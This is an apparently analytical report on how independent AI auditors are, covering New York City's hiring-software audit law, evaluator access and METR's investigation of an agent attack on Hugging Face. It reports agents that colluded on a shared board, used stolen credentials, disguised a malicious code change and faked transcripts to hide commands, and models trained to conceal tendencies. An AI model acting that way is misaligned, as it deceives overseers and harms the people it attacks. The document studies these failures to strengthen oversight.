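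The shortage of auditors could instead encourage honest reporting. If the law requires a developer to have an audit and only three firms can do it, the developer will find it hard to dismiss one of them. Suppose an honest auditor's chance of losing the contract falls from 40 to 10 per cent. Honesty then costs the auditor $1 million on average, less than the $1.5 million cost of softening the report in the original example. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors can have better incentives when there are few of them, but warn that American experience suggests this is not enough without regulatory oversight. The advantage also disappears if the audit is voluntary, because the developer can skip it.

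METR and some other evaluators take no fees from developers, so the calculation does not apply to them in its simplest form. They can still lose access, which they may value as much as an accounting firm values a fee. The bias described in the psychological research also does not require payment, since people judged the evidence differently once they had a connection with one side. This is a reason to take evaluators' social and working ties seriously, but the experiments do not show how large the effect is among specialists who know about the problem and disclose it.

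The biggest difference is that there is no agreed way to tell when a frontier audit is wrong. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney. A second team could also rerun an AI evaluation on the same version of a model and count how many hacking tasks it completed. But the most important conclusions in a frontier audit are judgements, such as whether the developer has shown that the risk of a catastrophe is very low. Two careful teams might disagree about that without either being biased.

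Later events will rarely show whether an AI auditor was wrong. Suppose an auditor says that a model is safe when it has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in the next year. In 99 cases out of 100, no catastrophe will happen and the auditor will look right. If one happens, the auditor could reply that it had called the risk low, not zero. AI auditors therefore have much less reason to fear exposure than accountants assessing a failing company, whom that fear may keep honest. The reassuring results on going-concern opinions are thus a poor guide to frontier AI, at least until there is a better way to check the auditors.

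Narrower systems are closer to the factories in Gujarat. If an auditor reports that hiring software selects men and women at similar rates, a second team can run the same applications through the same version and recalculate the rates. A regulator could do this for a random fifth of all audits and learn how often auditors chosen by companies reported false figures.

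## What happened when hiring software had to be audited before use?

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, enforced since July 2023, is a rare test of compulsory outside auditing before an AI system is used. It forbids employers and employment agencies to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The EU classes similar software as high-risk but lets the vendor assess it. Few New York employers have published an audit, and the published audits often reveal little about how a particular employer's software treats applicants. Most of the documented problems have causes other than auditors' dependence on their clients.

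### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify or rank job applicants and people up for promotion. The auditor must compare results for men and women, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Asian women. Before using the software, the employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice.

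The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) bars anyone who has helped use, develop or distribute the software from auditing it. During the audit, the auditor also may not work for the vendor or an employer that uses the software, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The first draft of the rules would have let a company's own staff do the audit if they had not developed or used the software. At a hearing on the next draft, a witness asked the department to restore this option, arguing that insiders often know the systems best, but the final rules exclude them.

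These rules cover self-review and share ownership, but they let the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor. They don't expressly ban auditors from consulting for the same client or charging a fee that depends on the result, although such a fee would be hard to reconcile with the general requirement of "objective and impartial judgment". The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says auditors don't need the department's approval.

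It also explains that the law requires no particular action after a bad result. An employer must therefore have the software audited before using it, but may then use it whatever the result, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

### The impact ratio and what it leaves out

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose an employer's software selects 200 of 500 men and 170 of 500 women. The selection rates are 40 and 34 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 34 divided by 40, or 0.85. American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

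The calculation omits applicants whose sex or race the employer does not know. Suppose another 200 people did not state their sex. The auditor must report how many there were, but doesn't have to report how many of them the software selected. If all 200 were women and the software rejected every one, the true rate for women would be 170 out of 700, and the ratio would be 0.61. If it selected every one, the ratio would be 1.32. Neither extreme is likely, but the reader can't work out the true ratio.

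Auditors may also pool data from several employers. Suppose a large employer selects 300 of 600 men and 300 of 600 women, while a small one sets a stricter threshold and selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5 at the small employer but 0.94 in the pooled data. The small employer may publish the pooled ratio if it contributed its data.

For software that gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, although employers often interview far fewer than half of applicants. If 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and they are 70 men and 30 women, the ratio at that cutoff is 0.43.

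Small groups cause a different problem, because the ratio comes without a margin of error. In one of the department's worked examples, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 because only three out of 12 scored above the median, and three more would have doubled the ratio. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, which avoids such erratic figures but often removes Indigenous applicants from the results. The law doesn't require auditors to check for bias by age or disability, or to check whether high scorers are good at the job.

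### Few employers published an audit

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 253 were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how it weighs the output. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit does not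 show whether the employer has broken the law or was never covered by it. Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

The sample was mainly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices sent only to people who applied. But a longer search also found few audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, which covered 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had a report among them. They found a 2024 successor for just 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

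Some employers have a reason not to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues calculated that ignoring the law could cost at most $547,500 a year in fines, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with low ratios for two groups, though possibly because it had stopped using the software. By September 2024, a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies that had posted reports, including two that had since removed them, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

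### What the published audits contained

Wright and colleagues found that nine of the 386 impact ratios they collected were below 0.8, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The results differ partly because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits, each of which reports many ratios. If every ratio had an independent 2 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, about a third of audits with 20 ratios would contain at least one.

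Missing data makes both figures hard to interpret. In Gerchick and colleagues' sample, 83 per cent of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The researchers calculated how far each ratio could move if all these applicants belonged to one group, and found that 70 per cent could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the share fell to 28 per cent.

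A few audits barely tested the software. The rules allow invented or specially collected "test data" when there are too few real records, and 16 per cent of reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores are roughly equal for every group, however biased the real software is.

Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stricter audit laws. They have published their data and code, so anyone can check whether they exaggerated their findings.

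### Enforcement

The department relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants rarely know that software rejected them, let alone whether the law covered it. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews.

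*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the city had received two complaints in two years. When state auditors made 12 test calls, the city sent only three to the right place. The city had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. This suggests that some of the missing audits and notices were real violations that a competent official could have spotted.

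The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI is one of the most frequent auditors under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money and staff. The firm expects more aggressive enforcement across the department's work under commissioner Sam Levine. *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

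### How close were auditors to their clients?

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some also sold these clients advice on managing data or reducing bias, and two said this kind of work paid better than helping with audits. Some thought an auditor should never advise a client, but one said that working closely with clients improved their records and so made a better audit possible. Two worried that the audit fee itself could compromise independence.

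Some employers had used another of their own departments as the auditor, although the final rule had already excluded employees from that role. This is the clearest breach of independence in the study and also a failure of enforcement, because nobody stopped them.

Access to data caused more trouble. Employers usually lease the software and the vendor often holds the data, but the law doesn't require the vendor to hand it over. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" to get it. Auditors also had a lot of freedom with the data they did get. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the law lets auditors exclude some past records, such as those from a certain period, if they disclose the exclusion. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that, if acting in bad faith, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Others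 described guessing applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city forbids. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women.

Interviews with 16 people can't show how common any of this was, and people who agree to discuss their work may be more careful than those who refuse. None of these studies had the applicants' records, so none could recalculate an auditor's figures to check them, the way researchers in Gujarat checked auditors' readings by measuring the same chimneys again.

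### HireVue, pymetrics and the right to describe an audit

Vendors had commissioned audits before the law required them. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA and announced in January 2021 that the audit supported its claims about fairness. Engler (2021), in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable*, objected that ORCAA had examined only one ready-made assessment for early-career candidates, so the audit could not establish that HireVue's products as a whole were fair. HireVue also set conditions for downloading the report, which made the dispute harder for outsiders to settle. Engler mainly criticized how HireVue described the findings, and ORCAA's work could have been sound within its narrow scope.

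Pymetrics, whose software judged candidates by how they played simple computer games, had closer ties to its auditors but was more open about the result. It paid researchers at Northeastern University to check whether the software correctly carried out the company's own test for bias, based on the four-fifths rule, and they concluded that it did. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the method and findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive. The researchers did not test whether people who did well at the games would do well at the job.

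Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini warn in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) that claims to have passed an audit are difficult to verify. Local Law 144 helps by making employers publish figures, but it doesn't stop anyone from exaggerating what the figures mean. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published report in which that auditor had failed a tool.

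### Which failures came from the auditors' ties?

One way to separate the causes is to imagine that the city had chosen and paid every auditor but left the rest of the law unchanged.

| Problem | Main cause | Would a city-appointed auditor have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few employers publish an audit | Employers decide whether the law covers them; weak enforcement | No |
| Employers withhold bad results | Employers control publication; weak enforcement | Only if the auditor also reported to the city |
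| Ratios hide missing applicants, pooled data and real thresholds | Narrow rules on what to calculate | No, unless the auditor did more than the rules require |
| Vendors refuse to share data | The law binds employers, not vendors | No, without a legal right to the data |
| Auditors use selective, guessed or random data | Loose rules and no repeat checks; a wish to please the client could make it worse | Possibly |
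| Companies audit themselves, or hire their own advisers | Ties between auditor and client | Yes |
| Auditors or vendors exaggerate good results | Commercial interest; no rules on how to describe an audit | Partly |

Only the last three rows give much support to the claim that dependence on clients spoiled the audits. In 53 per cent of published audits, auditors chosen and paid by companies reported at least one unfavourably low ratio, which is evidence against a stronger version of that claim. But this evidence is limited, because an auditor could help a client without falsifying a ratio, by choosing a set of applicants that produced favourable ones. Anyone who checked the published arithmetic would find it correct.

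## Can an auditor with no financial tie still depend on the developer?

An auditor that takes no fee from a developer can still depend on it for access to the model, records of what the model did, and the AI tools used to read those records. METR depended on OpenAI for all three when it investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating how about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart came to share a message board, and why about 700 of them joined the attack. As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free computing, worth roughly $400,000 this time. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, selected the transcripts and supplied the model that analysed most of them.

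### How much of the model can the auditor see?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by how much of the system's inner workings an auditor can examine. It compares black-box testing to judging software without reading its source code.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
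| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning | Failures that ordinary prompts and attacks bring out | Rare failures, hidden triggers, abilities behind a refusal |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Rare answers; more precise estimates of ability | Causes deeper inside the model |
| White-box | Examine and change everything inside the model, including its weights | Dormant abilities; the internal process behind a failure | Mistakes in how the company built or uses the model |
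| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, documents and internal test results | Flawed data and methods; risks nobody tested | Whether the model behaves as the documents describe |

Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who can see only the model's answers, and asks 1,000 times, has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. An auditor who can also see the probability the model assigns to each word can calculate the chance of that answer directly.

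If a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, a black-box auditor can't tell whether the model is able to. An auditor with deeper access can retrain the model on examples of compliance and ask again. The developer could also give the black-box auditor a version of the model that was never trained to refuse.

Casper and colleagues class retraining as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes some retraining in grey-box access. Because the label alone is ambiguous, an audit report should list what the auditor was able to do.

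Charnock and colleagues also propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine black-, grey- or white-box access with increasing amounts of information about the model. These levels are separate from the AI Assurance Levels, which grade confidence in a whole audit. They think developers could already offer AL2 safely. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access to a closed model. Goodfire's later project at OpenAI, which examines what happens inside models during training, appears to go further than the arrangements they surveyed.

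### A week of testing

Short testing periods limit what an auditor can do with this access. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, although the EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests, but they usually can't design new ones, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat those that broke. If they find no problems, it may be only because they ran out of time.

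More time delays the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during those 20 days, so the evaluators could end up describing a version nobody will use. Extra documents don't make up for a short deadline, because the evaluators need time to read them.

METR acknowledged that a full investigation of an incident like the one at Hugging Face could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. It originally had two days at OpenAI. OpenAI then invited it back twice and supplied more data, which METR says greatly improved the report. But METR could not repeat some of its earlier experiments on the larger dataset. OpenAI also limited how much text METR's tools could process, though it raised that limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute.

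Deeper access can be less risky for the developer if the auditor works on site in a secure facility, or sends commands through an interface while the model stays on the company's servers. Casper and colleagues call the second arrangement "de facto white-box" access when it lets the auditor run any analysis but not copy the weights. The developer may still be able to watch the tests, and the auditor can't take the evidence away to check it again later. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, could hide the model from the auditor and the tests from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in production, according to Brundage and colleagues.

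### Does deeper access find more?

An auditor with no financial tie does not always depend on the developer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden tendencies, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to avoid confessing to them. They then gave an AI investigator ten guesses at what each model was hiding. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary chat, and in 58 per cent with the best black-box tool, which used another model to generate many different prompts. White-box tools, which require access to a model's internals, helped with only some models. One that altered the model's internal signals to make it more honest cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

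*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. Three white-box tools each helped an AI auditor find a planted racial bias, but one of them made it worse at finding an age bias.

Both experiments used AI auditors and tendencies that researchers had planted, so a skilled human team might get more out of white-box access. They also provide little evidence about dormant abilities that only retraining would bring out. But they are good evidence against treating depth of access as a measure of audit quality. In *AuditBench*, the investigator often failed to use a tool that could have revealed the answer, or couldn't separate the useful output from the noise.

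*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the system itself. However, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) warns that models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

### Who could have changed the records?

An auditor with complete access to a company's logs still has to trust everyone who could have edited them. At OpenAI, this included the AI agents under investigation. Some had learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it found were small, obvious experiments, but its automated search missed others, and it couldn't rule out more skilful fakes.

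METR also had to check whether OpenAI had given it the right transcripts. It drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that had written it. METR concluded that the agents in its dataset had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. The check was well designed to find accidental gaps. But because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, the check would have been less useful for detecting whether a company had deleted the same agents from both.

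Random sampling works only when the auditor picks the sample. If someone has altered 5 per cent of a year's records, an auditor who picks 60 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered record. If the company picks the 60, the chance could be zero. The auditor must also be able to recognise an altered record, and a carefully forged log entry looks like a genuine one.

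Tamper-evident logging deals with that problem. Software turns each record into a short digital fingerprint, combines the fingerprints into one for the whole log, and regularly sends the combined fingerprint to an outside witness. Editing a record later changes its fingerprint, so the combined fingerprint no longer matches the witness's copy. This can't expose a record that was false when the software logged it. To guard against that, the company can run the software in sealed hardware that produces a signed statement of exactly which code ran. An attacker who defeated the hardware could still forge the statement.

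A genuine record may also cover less than readers assume. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander describe how Certisyn, a verification company, fingerprinted the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. At 74 of them, its tool stopped reading at its limit of exactly 8,388,608 bytes, so those fingerprints were correct but covered only the part the tool had read. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state what it was drawn from, whether the reading finished and what it leaves out. For instance, an intact log of a developer's public service contains no evidence about a model that only the developer's engineers use.

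### Looking for models nobody mentioned

Compute accounting can help an auditor find a model the developer has not disclosed. The auditor compares the computing power the developer had with the uses it reports. Suppose a developer had 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 1.8 million chip-days. Its disclosed training, experiments and customer services used 1.5 million, and repairs and idle time explain another 100,000, which leaves 200,000. If training a large model takes 150,000 chip-days, the developer could have trained one that the auditor has never seen.

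A gap in the accounting for compute does not prove that the company has a hidden model, since its engineers may have kept poor records. An audit can also miss a hidden model if the company rented chips elsewhere and did not disclose them. Brundage and colleagues say that compute accounting is hard to do well and that auditors at the lower assurance levels will probably have to take claims about computing on trust.

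### What should an auditor conclude from a refusal?

When a company refuses without justification, Brundage and colleagues recommend drawing an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the company's claim. They cite accounting standards as precedents, but those standards are milder. Under the international standard ISA 705, an accountant who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion. If the missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole, the accountant normally declines to give an opinion or resigns. None of these steps is a finding that the accounts are wrong.

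The milder response will often be fairer in AI too. METR could not question the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model afterwards, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a plausible safety reason, and METR reported the gap without treating it as a sign of guilt. A stronger inference would be reasonable if a developer gave no reason, refused a supervised test and withheld only the model that mattered most to its claim.

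Even an auditor not paid by the developer may hesitate to reach an unfavorable conclusion, for fear of losing its access. Brundage and colleagues recommend fair arbitration of disputes over access, which would also protect a company from an auditor who demanded irrelevant secrets.

### When the auditor's tools share the model's blind spots

Many of the Hugging Face transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The agent analysing the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the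 message board had approved the change.

METR found no specific evidence that its analysis agents had lied, though it was not confident it would have noticed. The agents' errors may have been ordinary mistakes, since METR has found AI agents unreliable at this kind of work before. But an auditor using the same model as the system it examines has an extra reason to worry, because both may overlook the same faults.

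Ghanem and Al-Bander use "substrate" to mean the technical components an AI system depends on, including its model, training data, tools, filters and hosting. An auditor's AI tools share a substrate with the audited system to the extent that these components overlap.

Suppose the company's system and the auditor each miss a fault with probability p. The correlation between their misses, ρ (rho), runs from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for identical ones. The chance that both miss the fault is

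p² + ρp(1 − p)

If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss a fault is p times p. The second term accounts for their tendency to miss the same faults. If each misses 20 per cent of faults, both miss 4 per cent when ρ is 0, 12 per cent when it is 0.5 and 20 per cent when it is 1. The auditor is there to catch the faults the company's system missed, and it would catch 80 per cent of them in the first case, 40 per cent in the second and none in the third.

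Hiring more auditors with the same blind spots helps less than their number suggests. If every pair of n auditors has correlation ρ, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, three auditors are worth 1.5, ten are worth 1.8 and a hundred are worth 1.98. The total never exceeds two.

### Would another company's model help?

Using another developer's model would probably help somewhat, but different developers' models also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence followed from another. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question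 would be expected if their errors had been independent. Their majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, about the same as the best single model.

The models judged sentences, so the figure may differ for audits. Some of the "errors" may also have been reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, although Kohli calculates that shared difficulty explains only a small part of the panel's poor performance.

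The effective number measures how much more reliable an average of several judgements is than a single one, but it doesn't determine the chance that every auditor misses the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander give two explanations for reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of faults with a correlation of about 0.44. If a common cause makes them all fail at once, a group of nine will miss 4.6 per cent of faults. If some faults are just harder to spot than others, the group might miss only 0.9 per cent. Adding reviewers would help much more in the second case, but an auditor can't determine which case applies by comparing reviewers in pairs.

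Human reviewers share no components with an AI system, but they can have trouble with the same difficult cases. Knight and Leveson found this problem in software in the 1980s, when they tested 27 versions of a program that people had written separately from one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. For some faults, a fixed rule is safer than another opinion. For example, a short program can compare an invoice with the order and the delivery note, and anyone can run it again.

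### Grading independence on three axes

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading each audit from 0 to 3 on control of the auditor, shared technology and the integrity of the evidence.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the audited system | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model version, tools and hosting | The system, which supplies its own account |
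| 1 | Another team in the same company | A different model version, with some shared tools, filters or hosting | The operator or provider, who can edit ordinary logs |
| 2 | An outside organisation the company hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | The provider, before a record enters the tamper-evident log |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays it, with enforceable access | No shared AI components; separate data path | Someone who defeats the sealed hardware |

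An auditor that doesn't know which components it shares with the system gets at most 1 for technology. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An auditor appointed by a regulator would therefore get 0 if it ran the company's own model on the system's account of itself.

The argument for this weakest-link rule is that a company needs only one weak point to get a clean report it doesn't deserve. A captured auditor will approve a system whatever the evidence shows, and forged records can mislead an honest one, as can tools that miss the same problems the system missed.

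### Where the 5.9 per cent comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their model to an AI agent that checks invoices. An internal audit team examines the agent using ordinary logs and a second agent from the same model family. The audit scores 1 for control, 0 for technology and 1 for evidence. In their model, the audit catches and reports 5.9 per cent of the faults the first agent missed, among the two types that would show up in those logs. It catches none of the other two types, which are an operator rewriting the log and secret coordination between the agents.

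The 5.9 per cent figure is calculated from assumed values, and nobody has measured it in a real audit. The calculation assumes that each agent misses 10 per cent of faults and that 90 per cent of those misses have a common cause, so the second agent catches 9.9 per cent of what the first missed. It also assumes that the internal team reports 60 per cent of what its agent catches, which reduces the 9.9 per cent to 5.9. Other plausible values for the shared misses and the reporting rate give results between 2.0 and 15.7 per cent. The calculation leaves out everything the human team might find for itself, so it is a poor estimate of how well any real internal audit would work.

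### Does the weakest link decide?

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested their rule on all 64 possible combinations of grades, comparing the overall grade with the model's detection rate for the type of fault the audit was worst at catching. Averaging the three grades made the audit look better than it was in 92 per cent of combinations, while using the lowest grade did so in 27 per cent. This is a good argument against averaging, at least within the model. But multiplying the three grades overstated the audit in only 16 per cent of combinations and ranked audits slightly better, though it was too pessimistic in 34 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the lowest grade.

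The rule sometimes ranks audits in the wrong order. An internal team with entirely separate technology and the best evidence gets an overall grade of 1 because it works for the company, yet in the model it catches and reports at least 51.6 per cent of every type of missed fault. An outside firm with 2 on all three axes gets a higher grade but catches and reports only 45.8 per cent of the types it handles worst. This happens because one step on the control axis isn't worth the same as one step on the technology axis. Since the detection rates come from assumptions made for the model, no version of this test can show that the rule works for real audits.

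METR's investigation at OpenAI is a useful real case. METR was an outside organisation that took no fee, but it had no enforceable right to be there, so it scores around 2 for control. Its analysis agents ran the same model as some of the attackers, so it scores 0 for technology. The evidence came from OpenAI's logs, so it scores 1 at most there. Under the weakest-link rule, the investigation would score 0 overall, the same as if OpenAI had let its agents report on themselves.

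That is too harsh, because METR's researchers read some of the transcripts, questioned nine OpenAI researchers and published findings that embarrassed the company. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three grades, which in this case are far more informative than the lowest one alone. A reader who saw 2, 0 and 1 would know that another developer's model and better-protected logs would have improved the investigation more than different funding.

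## Which reforms would make auditors more independent?

Each reform removes some ties between auditors and the organizations they audit but leaves others in place. Changing how auditors are paid would have made little difference to METR's Hugging Face investigation, because METR took no fee for it. Better-protected logs would not have stopped some New York employers from auditing themselves. Many of the reforms also shrink the already small group of people who can do the work.

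### Disclosure and standard contracts

The easiest reform is for auditors to disclose their ties to developers without cutting any of them. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators that includes METR, Transluce and SecureBio, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Developers and evaluators can write these conditions into their contracts.

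Under AEF-1, evaluators' pay must not depend on the result. Evaluators choose their own methods, including what to measure and what counts as a failure. They also disclose their conflicts of interest, the scope of the work and any limits on access or publication. People should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calls this strong guidance on financial conflicts.

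Standard terms cost little to adopt and make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient evaluator, but AEF-1 is voluntary and still lets the developer choose the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues also propose letting auditors report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company could not pass by withholding records.

A rule about shares misses some family ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, and there is no evidence that the marriage affected the findings. Readers should know about the marriage, but they cannot tell how much less to trust the report because of it. Disclosure is therefore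 more useful when it leads to action, such as having a second person check the work.

### How much income from one client?

Accountants usually limit one client's share of a firm's annual fees to 10 or 15 per cent, which is meant to let the firm survive losing that client. A firm with equal-sized clients needs at least seven to stay within 15 per cent and at least ten to stay within 10 per cent. Only six companies have signed the White House accord, so an auditor that worked only for them would exceed both limits.

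A firm with enough other income can stay within these limits. If it did one AAL-2 audit for $1 million, it would need total fees of about $6.7 million to meet the 15 per cent limit, or $10 million for the 10 per cent limit. A large accounting firm would easily meet both, while a specialist with 15 staff might meet neither.

Even with a limit on audit fees, a large firm can depend on a developer for other income, for example through a commercial partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic. A sensible limit would include income from such partnerships. Limiting income would not reduce METR's dependence on developers for access to their models.

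In a small market, a limit on the share of an auditor's fees that comes from one client could trigger safeguards in stages. The international code for accountants already works roughly this way for listed companies and similar clients. If one of them supplies more than 15 per cent of a firm's fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit, and after five years it normally has to give up the client. A version for frontier AI might start at 30 per cent and fall as more auditors enter the market, though nobody has tested what the right number would be.

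### Bans on consulting

After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which bars accounting firms from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want the same rule for AI auditors, who would not be allowed to sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that research on financial auditing shows that incentives of this kind systematically bias findings in management's favour. That claim is too strong for consulting fees, because studies disagree about their effect. The better argument for banning auditors from consulting for the companies they audit is that a ban prevents them from reviewing their own work, which is a problem whatever they were paid.

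Under the ban on selling advice, auditors could not be hired to fix the flaws they find, though they may know best how to do it, and small firms would lose work that often pays better than auditing. Auditors should still be free to recommend repairs in their reports. They could say that a filter against biological weapons requests misses those in Portuguese, but someone else would have to rebuild it. The ban also would not cover unpaid joint research, such as Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI on training against scheming. To cover that, the rule would have to stop auditors from judging any method they helped to develop, paid or not.

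### Cooling-off periods and rotation

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an auditor and a company it audits. It reduces the chance that new auditors will judge their own work or their recent colleagues, and it gives auditors less reason to write a favourable report in the hope of being hired by the company. Such moves happen in frontier AI; Curi reports, for example, that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

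How long engineers should wait before auditing a former employer depends on which tie the wait is meant to weaken. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so after a year there would be about six newer models. Less of the engineer's own work would be left to review, but the engineer's knowledge would also be out of date, while friendships and shares last longer. A ban of six months or a year on auditing a former employer, with a separate rule about shares, would probably lose less expertise than a two-year ban on everyone.

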